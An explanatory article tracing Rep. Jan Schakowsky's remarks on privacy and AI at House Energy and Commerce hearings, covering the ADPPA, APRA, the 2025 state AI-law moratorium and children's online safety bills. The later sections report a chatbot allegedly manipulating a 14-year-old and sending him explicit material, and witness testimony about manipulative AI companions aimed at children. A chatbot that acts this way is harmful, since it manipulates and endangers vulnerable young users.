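# Jan Schakowsky's statements on artificial intelligence at House Energy and Commerce hearings

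## 2022 to 2024: her role on the committee and the case for a national privacy law

Jan Schakowsky is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Illinois. She is the ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles consumer protection, privacy and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. She chaired the subcommittee in 2022, when Democrats held the majority and it was called the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce. It was renamed Innovation, Data, and Commerce in 2023 and Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade in 2025. She has regularly used its hearings on privacy, children's online safety and AI to set out what she wants Congress to require of technology companies.

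She came to the subject as a consumer advocate. According to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *About Jan*, she led a campaign in 1969 to put freshness dates on supermarket products. She later spent nine years as program director of Illinois Public Action, a public interest group, and then ran the Illinois State Council of Senior Citizens until 1990. She served eight years in the state legislature and was first elected to Congress in 1998. She helped write a 2008 law on the safety of toys and other children's products, according to an older edition of the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *About Jan*. In 2024 the House voted 388 to 24 to pass her TICKET Act, which deals with hidden charges on event tickets, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Consumer Protection*. These measures made sellers disclose something or meet a standard, and she has taken a similar approach to personal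 data and algorithms.

### How members speak at a hearing

Members get very little time to speak at hearings. At the subcommittee's privacy hearing on March 1, 2023, transcribed in full in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), the subcommittee chair spoke first, followed by Schakowsky and then the chair and ranking member of the full committee. Each had five minutes. The witnesses then testified for five minutes each before members asked them questions. Committee rules place every member's opening statement in the record.

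A member's prepared statement, which the committee releases, can differ from what the member says aloud. Schakowsky's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2023) for that March hearing starts with the claim that the committee had made it "almost to the finish line" on privacy. At the hearing, she started with her pride in the subcommittee's work and said "We were almost there" a few sentences later. She did not mention AI in her spoken remarks, although Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who then chaired the full committee, did mention it.

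A member can also yield, or give the remaining time to a colleague. Schakowsky's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), for a hearing on June 3 of that year, is under 60 words long and ends with her yielding to Representative Mullin. Statements by colleagues in yielded time and answers from witnesses should be attributed to the people who gave them, though Schakowsky's questions to witnesses do show what she wanted on the record.

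### What federal law can do to a state law

Much of the argument in Congress over privacy and AI is about whether federal law should override state law, which is known as preemption. California's Consumer Privacy Act, for example, entitles residents to ask a retailer to delete the data it holds on them.

A federal floor sets a national minimum but lets states be stricter, so she keeps that right. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, a Senate bill by the Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell, took this approach. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) explains that Cantwell's bill would have preempted state laws only where they gave less protection. If California later tightened its rule, the retailer would have to follow the tighter rule.

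If a federal law replaces the state's, a Californian loses her state right to deletion and gets a federal one, which may be as good or better. But California can no longer improve on it, and if the technology changes, she has to wait for Congress or a federal regulator to act.

A moratorium suspends the state right without replacing it. House Republicans proposed one in 2025 that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A similar moratorium on privacy laws would leave California's statute on the books but unenforceable, and the retailer could ignore her request unless another law required it to respond.

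Schakowsky sponsored two bills between 2022 and 2024, and both mainly used replacement.

### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

The first was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). Schakowsky introduced it in June 2022 with Rodgers, the New Jersey Democrat Frank Pallone and the Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *ADPPA Formally Introduced in the House and Modified* (2022). Earlier that month, she had chaired the subcommittee's hearing on the draft. After the subcommittee's vote on June 23, WilmerHale noted that preemption and individuals' right to sue might remain points of dispute. The full committee nevertheless approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20.

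The ADPPA would have regulated AI through its rules on personal data. A company that scores apartment applicants illustrates how the bill's provisions would have worked together.

First, the bill's data minimization rule would have let the company collect, use or transfer personal data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a service the person had asked for, or for one of seventeen permitted purposes. The company could not have gathered everything available about applicants in case some of it proved predictive. The rule would also have limited the data used to train AI models. For example, a firm that held purchase records to fill orders could have trained a model on them only if that use fit one of the permitted purposes.

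A second provision would have barred most businesses from using the data in a way that discriminated on the basis of race, gender, sexual orientation or another protected characteristic. It addressed algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system unjustifiably treats people in a protected group worse. A company big enough to count as a "large data holder" would also have had to carry out an algorithm impact assessment, describing among other things the steps it took to reduce potential harms. The company would have submitted the assessment to the FTC, and to Congress on request. This arrangement would have depended a good deal on the company's examination of its own system and the FTC's willingness to read the result critically.

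The ADPPA would have let a rejected applicant sue a company they believed had broken the law, without waiting for a regulator to act. This private right of action would have taken effect two years after enactment. Applicants would first have had to notify the FTC or their state attorney general. Before suing a smaller business or seeking a court order to stop a practice, they would also have had to give the company a chance to fix the problem. Those who won could have recovered damages and attorneys' fees.

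In exchange, the bill would have preempted state laws "covered by the provisions" of the ADPPA, including the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. It exempted sixteen categories of state law, including general consumer protection laws and data breach notification rules. It also exempted several statutes by name. Illinois, Schakowsky's own state, would have kept its Biometric Information Privacy Act and its Genetic Information Privacy Act. Californians would have kept their right to sue over data breaches, and the state's privacy agency could have enforced the federal law.

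California's attorney general and nine colleagues from other states objected that the bill would cap privacy rights instead of setting a minimum that states could exceed. They argued that states need to be able to respond as technology changes. Supporters replied that the federal protections were strong and would apply nationwide. Forty-eight public interest groups called the bill a "meaningful compromise" in a letter to Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The bill clearly offered more protection to people in states with no privacy law, but its value to Californians depended on how much they trusted Congress, which had not yet passed such a law, to keep it current. Pelosi, who is from California, did not bring the bill to the floor, and Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, complained of "major enforcement holes". The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

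### October 2023: "include in that AI"

Schakowsky explicitly made the connection to AI at a hearing on October 18, 2023. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Safeguarding Data and Innovation"* (2023) lists a prepared statement from her. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported her spoken remarks.

She reminded the subcommittee that its privacy bill had passed the full committee almost unanimously and said members needed to return to it "right away". She added, "And we need then to include in that AI." States were moving ahead without Congress, she said, and she had wanted something nationwide that would protect consumers. She proposed starting with the privacy law and building AI rules into it, but in the remarks MeriTalk quotes she did not say what those rules should contain, such as new duties for developers or a wider version of the ADPPA's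 algorithm assessments.

She also said that 13 states had adopted privacy laws "in the last year." In her statement six months later, she gave the number as 12 since 2022, so the October figure probably included every such law to date.

Speakers at the hearing largely agreed that a privacy law should come first. Bilirakis, by then the subcommittee's chair, said AI applications rest on collecting "properly permissioned information", and that without a data standard bad actors could exploit people's most sensitive information. Jon Leibowitz, who chaired the FTC under President Obama, called federal privacy legislation a "critical first step" toward responsible AI and titled his written testimony *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation* (Leibowitz, 2023). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to Schakowsky and the other committee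 leaders for the hearing. It described a comprehensive privacy law as a "foundational pillar of AI governance" and urged the committee to pass the ADPPA again (CDT, 2023).

Leibowitz went further than Schakowsky on state laws. He preferred federal legislation on AI to a "patchwork of state statutes", however well meant, and told members that the ADPPA's provisions were stronger than those of any single state. Even if he was right, that does not fully answer the attorneys general's objection, which concerned laws states might want to write later. The actor Clark Gregg spoke for the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which was fighting unauthorized use of its members' voices and likenesses. He wanted everyone to have safeguards for their biometric data (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints or voice prints).

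The more basic obstacle that day was the lack of a House speaker. The post had been vacant for 16 days, and Pallone doubted that the House could accomplish anything until it chose someone. Schakowsky asked colleagues to get back to "being a Congress that can act".

### April 2024: the American Privacy Rights Act

The committee did not revive the ADPPA. On April 7, 2024, Rodgers and Cantwell released a draft of a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), that borrowed a good deal from it. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) sets out the main differences. APRA would have let individuals sue as soon as it took effect, without the ADPPA's two-year wait. It would also have exempted small businesses altogether and given people a right to opt out of certain algorithms.

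Ten days later the subcommittee held a hearing on the draft and several children's safety bills. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Schakowsky (2024) called APRA a "significant step forward" and thanked Rodgers for it. She wrote that companies increasingly use personal data to decide what products people see, what prices they get and "what opportunities they qualify for". The bill would let consumers opt out of having an algorithm decide whether they can "access housing, employment, or healthcare". The statement never uses the term artificial intelligence, but the opt-out is her most concrete proposal on automated decisions from these years.

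The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), a discussion draft from that April, broadly defines a covered algorithm as a computational process, including one that uses machine learning or other AI techniques, that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision-making" by using covered data. A program that only ranks applicants for a human manager would therefore count.

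Other definitions narrowed the right, and for employment they narrowed it more than her summary suggests. The draft excluded "employee information" from covered data, and that term included data about job applicants that a company holds solely for the application. The opt-out would thus appear not to cover a hiring program that read only the application, though it would cover one that also used purchased data about the applicant. The small-business exemption would probably have excused many small landlords as well.

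Schakowsky asked for three improvements to the bill. She wanted strong protection for data such as fingerprints and DNA, which Illinois already protected by statute, and tougher treatment of data brokers, the companies that trade in information about people they never deal with. She cited brokers' lists with names like "Suffering Seniors", which help scammers find victims. She also wanted to "build on the strong civil rights protections in this bill", but did not say what she would add. The bill would ban using personal data in ways that discriminate against a protected class and require large data holders to assess the impact of their algorithms.

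Like the ADPPA, APRA would have displaced many state laws. No state could "adopt, maintain, enforce, or continue in effect" a law covered by the bill's provisions, with exceptions including general consumer protection laws and protections for employee and health information. Republicans presented this as an advantage. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The American Privacy Rights Act Puts People in Control of Their Data* said the bill "eliminates the patchwork of state laws". In April, Schakowsky mentioned the state laws only as evidence that Congress had fallen behind. Two years later, she would list the blocking of stronger state laws among her objections to a bill that Republicans wrote without Democrats.

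In exchange, consumers would be able to see, correct, delete and export the data a company held on them, and refuse targeted advertising. Companies would need express consent before transferring sensitive data such as health records or precise location. A data minimization rule would apply whether or not anyone objected, which matters because few people read privacy notices. A new FTC bureau would enforce the rules, and state attorneys general could too. Individuals could sue over certain violations, including breaches of their data and the use of genetic or biometric information without consent. In some of those cases, they could claim remedies already available under Illinois or California law.

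### June 2024: the civil rights sections disappear

On May 23 the subcommittee unanimously approved a revised draft of the bill, as Lamont (2024) wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in *FPF Statement on the House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee*. On June 20 the committee posted another version without the section on civil rights and algorithms, which had contained the discrimination ban and the impact assessments. This version also lacked the section that let people opt out of consequential decisions by algorithm, the right Schakowsky had singled out in April. *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates*, by the law firm Hunton, lists both sections among the removals in the bill introduced on June 25 as H.R. 8818.

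The title page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), as introduced that day, lists Rodgers, Pallone, Bilirakis and Schakowsky as its sponsors. The bill did not include the civil rights protections that Schakowsky had asked Congress to build on ten weeks earlier.

An encyclopedia article, *American Privacy Rights Act*, describes the June revisions as concessions to both sides: the bill would preempt fewer state laws, as Democrats wanted, and would drop the civil rights and AI provisions, as some Republicans wanted. H.R. 8818 would still have replaced most state rules, but it did contain a new clause allowing states to give children and teenagers greater protection than the federal law. That may explain why the Democratic sponsors stayed on the bill. Schakowsky may also have hoped to restore the dropped provisions later, but nothing she published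 that week confirms this.

Civil rights organizations rejected the trade. In a letter that more than 50 groups signed, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2024) asked the committee to postpone its vote and restore the provisions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act* noted that even Rodgers' earlier privacy bill had included anti-discrimination provisions, and objected that the new draft exempted data that stays on a person's device. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) called the draft "worse than no bill" because it would override state consumer protections and no longer offered protection against data-driven discrimination in return. The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* reported similar anger among privacy advocates.

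This criticism applies to the trade of state privacy laws for a federal one. Preempting state law is easier to defend when the federal law is stronger, and H.R. 8818's provisions on automated decisions were much weaker than those in the version the subcommittee approved in May.

The deletions did not secure enough Republican support either. The committee had scheduled its markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it, for June 27. A Republican staff member walked in five minutes before the start and cancelled it, according to *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had met the committee's Republicans the evening before, without Rodgers. Scalise's public concerns included the private right of action, which the June draft kept,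 and Representative Buddy Carter of Georgia said many Republicans on the committee shared that worry. In *What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), Rodgers told Axios that she thought at the start of the week that she had the votes in committee, but that House Republican leaders did not support the bill in its current form.

Industry groups were also dissatisfied. Feiner reported in The Verge (*A meeting to consider a bipartisan privacy bill just crumbled*) that TechNet, whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, thought the bill preempted too little state law and allowed too many lawsuits. The Software & Information Industry Association welcomed the removal of the civil rights and algorithm provisions but still found "significant issues" in what remained. The opposition from Republican leaders seems to have been decisive, because they could keep the bill off the floor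 even if the committee approved it.

Schakowsky responded the same day in a statement that appears on her office's *Privacy* page. She said she was "furious" that Republican leaders "did the bidding of Big Tech and special interests" and had derailed a bipartisan effort. Feiner quotes another passage of the statement, in which she said that APRA "provides foundational data privacy rights for consumers" and that it was unacceptable to make families wait any longer. The quoted passages concern the cancellation, and neither Feiner nor IAPP quotes her on the loss of the civil rights sections. The committee never rescheduled the vote, and APRA expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

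## February to July 2025: the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws

When the new Congress met in January 2025, Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. The subcommittee's first hearing of the term, on February 12, was about AI in manufacturing, and Schakowsky asked what would happen to factory workers.

In her prepared statement, Schakowsky accepted that AI could help American manufacturers but said the benefits "must flow to workers". Most of the statement concerned the new administration. She blamed President Trump and Elon Musk for "chaos" that had already led to layoffs, and she objected to the attempt to close the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to police banks and lenders. She said the bureau had returned over $20 billion to consumers.

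Her spoken version was milder. She defended the bureau but named neither Trump nor Musk, according to the transcript, *AI in Manufacturing* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025). She said tech companies had enjoyed "free rein from the beginning" and asked, if AI was going to do more of the manufacturing, "what is going to happen to everyday Americans?"

Schakowsky put that question to Elisabeth Reynolds, a professor of the practice at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after asking how to bring more women into the industry. Reynolds said that technology had replaced workers in the past, reducing middle-class jobs and widening inequality. She said AI might do better if employers used it to guide less-educated workers through tasks they had not trained for. Barbara Humpton, who ran Siemens USA, had told members categorically that technology would not replace people, and pointed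 to 500,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs.

Another witness, Jason Oxman, who led a technology trade group, gave an example that complicates Humpton's answer. He described an Ericsson factory in Texas where output per employee had risen by 120 percent. A factory with that gain can make the same amount with fewer than half the workers, so the effect on jobs depends on how much more it can sell. Schakowsky told Reynolds there had to be a place for people who were not the most educated or the wealthiest, but she did not propose how Congress could ensure that.

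### April 9: who should deal with the risks

The full committee met on April 9 to discuss the electricity that AI will need. Schakowsky spent her five minutes on risk. She complained that Congress had "never done anything to rein in Big Tech" despite her long work on privacy with Bilirakis, according to the hearing transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025). She then asked David Turk, President Biden's former deputy energy secretary, who should be addressing the risks of AI.

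Turk answered that companies should lead but could not do it alone, because they do not employ experts on nuclear weapons. He wanted government specialists to test models before release by trying to get dangerous help out of them (red teaming), to make sure that terrorists could not use a model to develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He thought this testing should be compulsory. He also wanted rules to keep companies from feeding people's private information into their models.

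Schakowsky asked whether Congress should play a role, and Turk said, "Absolutely." She thanked him but took no position on his proposal for compulsory testing. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said earlier in the hearing that he favored a lighter arrangement in which the government would know what the companies were doing.

### The moratorium and the May markup

A month later the committee's Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who had succeeded Rodgers as chair, released the text on May 11 as part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority.

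The AI section first gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI. The moratorium came in a later subsection, quoted in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). For ten years from enactment, no state or local government could enforce "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems.

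The ban would have applied to existing state laws as well as future ones. It also covered automated decision systems, so it would have applied to laws on much simpler software than chatbots, such as programs that score tenants or job applicants.

The proposed ban would have exempted state laws whose main purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it, as well as general laws that did not single AI out. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, later gave state laws against fraudulent and deceptive business practices as an example of such general laws.

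Hendrix traces the idea to a May 2024 proposal by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. Thierer called for a "learning period" that would limit burdensome federal AI mandates as well as state ones. The House text restricted only the states, and Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, pointed out that the restriction would apply whether or not Congress wrote its own rules.

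Schakowsky objected at once, calling the ban "a giant gift to Big Tech" on May 12, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations* (2025). The committee began its markup the next day, and Pallone offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. An unsigned summary, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), gives the main arguments. Pallone said the ban would leave states powerless against harmful algorithms. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, thought preemption might be appropriate for AI but objected to ten years. Obernolte replied that conflicting state laws would interfere with the federal spending, and that the moratorium would last only until Congress passed a preemptive law. He may have expected it to end then, but the operative clause set a period of ten years.

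The amendment to remove the moratorium failed 24 to 29, and the committee then approved that part of the bill 29 to 24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). The committee had 24 Democrats, so Schakowsky evidently voted for the amendment. It is less clear what she said, because the unsigned summary lists her among the amendment's supporters but attributes no argument to her, and House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 4 Committee Prints, Full Committee* (2025) links to an opening statement from Pallone but none from her.

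### May 21: "zero time"

The subcommittee held its hearing on AI regulation on May 21, a week after the committee had voted. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, said members should have had the discussion before the vote. It was the subcommittee's first hearing since Schakowsky had announced her retirement, and Bilirakis opened with a tribute to her. She told him she would be there for about another year and a half.

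In her 65-word prepared statement, *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, Schakowsky (2025) called the moratorium a "big handout to Big Tech". She wrote that state laws protect consumers' privacy and data and help stop scams, and that Congress should be passing "comprehensive federal legislation to protect consumers". She argued that the Republican bill only took rights away, "leaving consumers unprotected online".

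Her spoken remarks were longer and angrier, and they left out much of that argument. The transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), shows that she talked about scams. She said that people were already losing out to them, that allowing ten years of this was "just insane" and "reckless", and that the right period was "zero time". Her remarks made clear that she wanted no gap in consumer protection, but she did not mention state laws or call for a federal one.

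She also said of the ten-year pause, "We haven't done that for anything else." Congress had done something comparable in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet, initially for three years. Thierer, who testified that morning, cited the act. It is a precedent for Congress restricting states while an industry grows, but a weak one for suspending laws that protect people from harm.

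Schakowsky yielded the rest of her time to Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but she thought the moratorium would give Congress another reason not to act. She also blamed Republican leaders for killing the 2024 privacy bill.

Schakowsky questioned Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. She asked Kak which dangers to consumers were the most serious and what Congress should regulate. Kak cited new kinds of scams and manipulative AI companions aimed at vulnerable people, including children. She also cited opaque systems that affect people's chances in education, housing and healthcare, and algorithms that use personal data to raise prices, hold down wages or help companies collude. She added that small businesses also needed protection because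 sellers of AI make claims they cannot always back up.

In her opening testimony, Kak had described a grandmother in Texas who received a call asking for bail money in a voice indistinguishable from her grandson's, before a suspicious bank teller stepped in. She had also said that automated systems cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and produced false accusations of unemployment insurance fraud against 40,000 people in Michigan. The last two cases are evidence of how much damage a bad automated decision can do, but they happened in state benefit programs, so they support rules on how governments use such software as much as rules for technology companies. The moratorium could have suspended both kinds of rules, since its wording did not distinguish between them.

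Schakowsky closed by saying that Congress should put consumers first and that "if we need to do some smart regulation" members should be discussing it. Bilirakis said he "couldn't agree more" and soon repeated "smart regulation" with approval. She had not said what such regulation would require, which made it easy for him to agree. Kak was more specific in answers to other members, saying she wanted companies to tell people when they are dealing with a bot, limit the data they collect, and check that their systems work as advertised.

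### Would consumers have been unprotected?

Thierer told the subcommittee that a moratorium would not leave consumers unprotected, because laws on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights and consumer protection already apply to AI. He quoted Democratic officials in support. Regulators in the Biden administration had said in 2023 that they could enforce existing law against automated systems, and the Massachusetts attorney general had said much the same about state law. Obernolte said anyone who thought the bill suspended general consumer protection laws should "read the freaking bill".

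They were right on that point, and Schakowsky's word "unprotected" was too strong. Cloning a grandson's voice to steal bail money is fraud, and a state could have prosecuted it as fraud under any version of the moratorium. A state attorney general could also have used a general consumer protection statute against a company that lied about its AI product.

The moratorium threatened laws written specifically for AI. For example, it would have suspended any state rule requiring companies that sell voice-cloning tools to check that the speaker had consented. Such a rule could prevent the call to the grandmother, whereas fraud law applies only after someone has made it. The moratorium would also have suspended any state right to refuse an automated decision about a job or an apartment, which is close to the right Schakowsky had praised in the 2024 privacy bill.

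An anti-scam law's survival would therefore have depended on how the legislature had drafted it. A limit on all automated calls had a good chance of surviving, but a separate rule for calls with AI-generated voices probably did not. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told the hearing that 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress about the laws they feared losing, including laws against spam calls and texts. The attorneys general, who enforce such laws, evidently did not think the exemption for general statutes was enough.

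Republicans then narrowed the ban before the bill left the House. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that they exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said the changes mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. A state that had made it a crime to clone a voice for fraud could have kept prosecuting people for it, but could not have enforced civil rules on the companies that make the tools.

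Kak told Schakowsky that without those civil rules, ordinary people would have to rely on long, costly and complicated lawsuits, and that some harms cannot be put right afterwards. This is a good reply to Thierer where individuals are concerned. A person whom a secret algorithm has turned down for an apartment may not know there is anything to sue over, and a disclosure law would let them find out. Her reply is less persuasive about state attorneys general, who could still have brought cases under general law on behalf of many people at once.

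Pallone asked who would enforce a federal AI law even if Congress passed one. He said the Trump administration was firing technical experts and ending the bipartisan character of independent commissions. Clarke gave the attempt to dismiss the FTC's Democratic members as an example. Kim Schrier of Washington read Pallone's statement because he was at the Rules Committee, and the Energy and Commerce Democrats published nearly the same text under her name as *Rep. Schrier Opening at Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Schrier, 2025). Schakowsky was also counting on federal legislation, so Pallone's doubt applies to her plan too and strengthens the case for letting states enforce whatever Congress passes.

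### The patchwork argument

The Republicans' main reason for the moratorium was the number of state bills. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, delivering Guthrie's opening statement, said state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills since January, with different definitions and requirements. Obernolte said the moratorium was for "two innovators in a garage" who, unlike a large company, cannot pay lawyers to follow all the bills. Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, said differing state rules had made it hard for a start-up he once ran to compete with a larger rival.

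The figure of 1,000 overstates the burden because it counts introduced bills, and most bills never become law. Kak said about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. When Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked for data on what a patchwork of state laws would cost, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce cited a European estimate of 330,000 euros to comply with one part of the EU's AI law. Heather acknowledged that good figures for Colorado's law did not yet exist.

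Colorado gave the Republicans their best evidence. Its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed a broad AI law in 2024 but warned at the time that it would create a "complex compliance regime". He now supported a federal moratorium, though Hendrix reported that, according to a spokesman, Polis would prefer one lasting two to four years.

Several Democrats accepted that a single national law would be better than fifty state ones, but they disagreed with Republicans about whether national protections or preemption should come first. Schrier wanted Congress to pass the protections and then deal with preemption. Obernolte feared that this would fail, as he said it had with privacy, where states passed their own laws first and then became the chief opponents of a federal law that would override them. He hoped a moratorium would get everyone to negotiate and said he would like it to last "months,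 not years".

The two privacy bills only partly support his argument, since California's objections helped to stop the first but Republican leaders stopped the second. A moratorium would also have given technology companies ten years without state AI rules, and so less reason to accept federal ones, while consumer advocates would have had to bargain for any protection at all. Unlike Schakowsky's privacy bills, the moratorium offered people no federal rights in return. This is the strongest point in her prepared statement, but she left it out when she spoke.

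### The Senate removes it

The House passed the reconciliation bill, including the moratorium, by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. In the Senate, the provision faced political opposition and a procedural obstacle, the Byrd rule, which allows senators to strike anything from a reconciliation bill that is extraneous to the budget. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves lawmakers of both parties, had warned the House committee that the moratorium might violate the rule, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Cantwell told the same outlet that the House wording was "probably too broad" and that national standards should not block all state activity.

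Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to fit the rule. His version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund. At the end of June, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4.

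## December 2025 to March 2026: children's online safety and AI chatbots

On December 2, 2025, five months after the Senate dropped the moratorium, the subcommittee held a hearing on 19 bills to protect children online. The bills renewed the argument over state law.

In her prepared statement, Schakowsky accused Big Tech of making billions by "exploiting and manipulating our children" and said the bills were "not enough". She wanted a comprehensive privacy law for all Americans. Until Congress passed one, she wrote, blocking states from protecting kids was "a shameless handout to corporations and billionaires".

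She did not use that phrase in her opening remarks, where she said the Republican legislation would not do the job, according to Hendrix's transcript. She described meeting three women in the audience whose children had died and who had been coming for five years. She briefly lost her thread, then complained that states "cannot do their own bill". She yielded to Representative Kevin Mullin of California. Like Pallone in May, he asked who would enforce new federal rules, and he said the FTC's chair was cutting its staff.

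### The Kids Online Safety Act and the missing duty of care

The best-known bill was Bilirakis's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican staff summarized it for members in *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2025). A platform that knew a user was a minor would have to turn on its most protective settings by default. It would also have to give parents tools to manage the child's use, stop advertising illegal products to minors, and send audited reports to the FTC.

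The Senate's version of KOSA also contained a duty of care, which the House sponsors left out. A duty of care is a legal obligation on a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to its users. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the text the House eventually adopted requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a list of harms, while the Senate bill requires platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in creating any design feature, so as to prevent and mitigate harm to minors.

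Marc Berkman, who runs the Organization for Social Media Safety, told the subcommittee about Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died after taking fentanyl-laced drugs from a dealer he had found on social media. In a case like his, a regulator applying the House wording could ask whether the platform had a reasonable policy on drug sales and enforced it. Under the Senate wording, the regulator could also ask whether the company had taken care in designing the feature that connected the dealer with the teenager, so a company that met the House standard might still violate the Senate bill.

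Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Democrats' witness, called the duty of care "overly broad" and was encouraged that the House bill narrowed it. She worried that companies would take down lawful speech to avoid liability. When Schakowsky asked about LGBTQ children, Ruane said that censorship incentives in some of the House bills, and in the Senate's KOSA, could cut those children off from material that platforms often mistake for sexual content. Schakowsky did not say whether she wanted the Senate's wording.

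### The chatbot bills

Two of the 19 bills were specifically about AI chatbots. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored both. Their AWARE Act would have the FTC produce educational material on chatbots for parents, teachers and children, and their SAFE Bots Act would put duties on chatbot companies.

The version of the SAFE Bots Act that the House passed the following June would require a company to tell a minor that its chatbot is an AI system at the start of their first conversation and whenever the minor asks (Congressional Record, 2026). If the minor brings up suicide, the company would have to show how to reach a crisis hotline. The chatbot would have to suggest a break after three hours of continuous use, and it could not claim to be a licensed professional. The company would also need reasonable policies on sexual exploitation,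 gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

These duties seem modest compared with the harms members described. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat who supported the bill, told the hearing about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide in 2024. Soto said a chatbot had manipulated the boy and sent him sexually explicit material. His mother has sued for wrongful death. Under the SAFE Bots Act, a boy who mentioned suicide would have seen a hotline number. But the bill does not list suicide among the harms for which a company must have a policy, so it would not directly require the company to keep its chatbot from encouraging suicide. The bill also defines sexual exploitation by referring to crimes such as enticement and child pornography, so an explicit conversation with a chatbot might not qualify.

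Schakowsky did not make this criticism, and she did not mention chatbots or AI in her prepared statement, spoken opening or questions to Ruane. She complained about online platforms and Big Tech in general. She had heard about the problem in May, when she asked Amba Kak about the worst dangers to consumers and Kak named manipulative AI companions. Other members, including Guthrie, Pallone and Soto, talked about chatbots in December.

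### What "relates to" could do to a state law

Schakowsky asked Ruane to name the biggest gap in the legislation, and Ruane chose preemption. Many of the bills would have overridden any state law that "relates to" their provisions. This wording is so broad that it could override a state law simply for dealing with the same subject, even if the state law was stricter than the federal rule and a company could easily obey both.

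Ruane gave the example of Texas, which treats all children's data as sensitive and protects it more strictly than the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. One of the 19 bills, known as COPPA 2.0, would have updated that act. It would probably also have displaced the Texas rule, because the rule relates to the collection of children's data. An app that recorded the location of a 12-year-old in Houston would then have had to meet only the requirements of COPPA 2.0, while an adult in Houston would still have had the state's protections. Ruane said children would likely end up with less protection at the state level than they already had.

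Schakowsky replied that "the idea that the states cannot do anything" was "quite shocking", and that members should start over. She was exaggerating a little, since state attorneys general could have enforced KOSA and several of the other bills, and states could have kept laws on unrelated subjects. But the package covered social media, app stores, video games, data brokers and chatbots, so it would have left states little room for their own laws on children's online safety.

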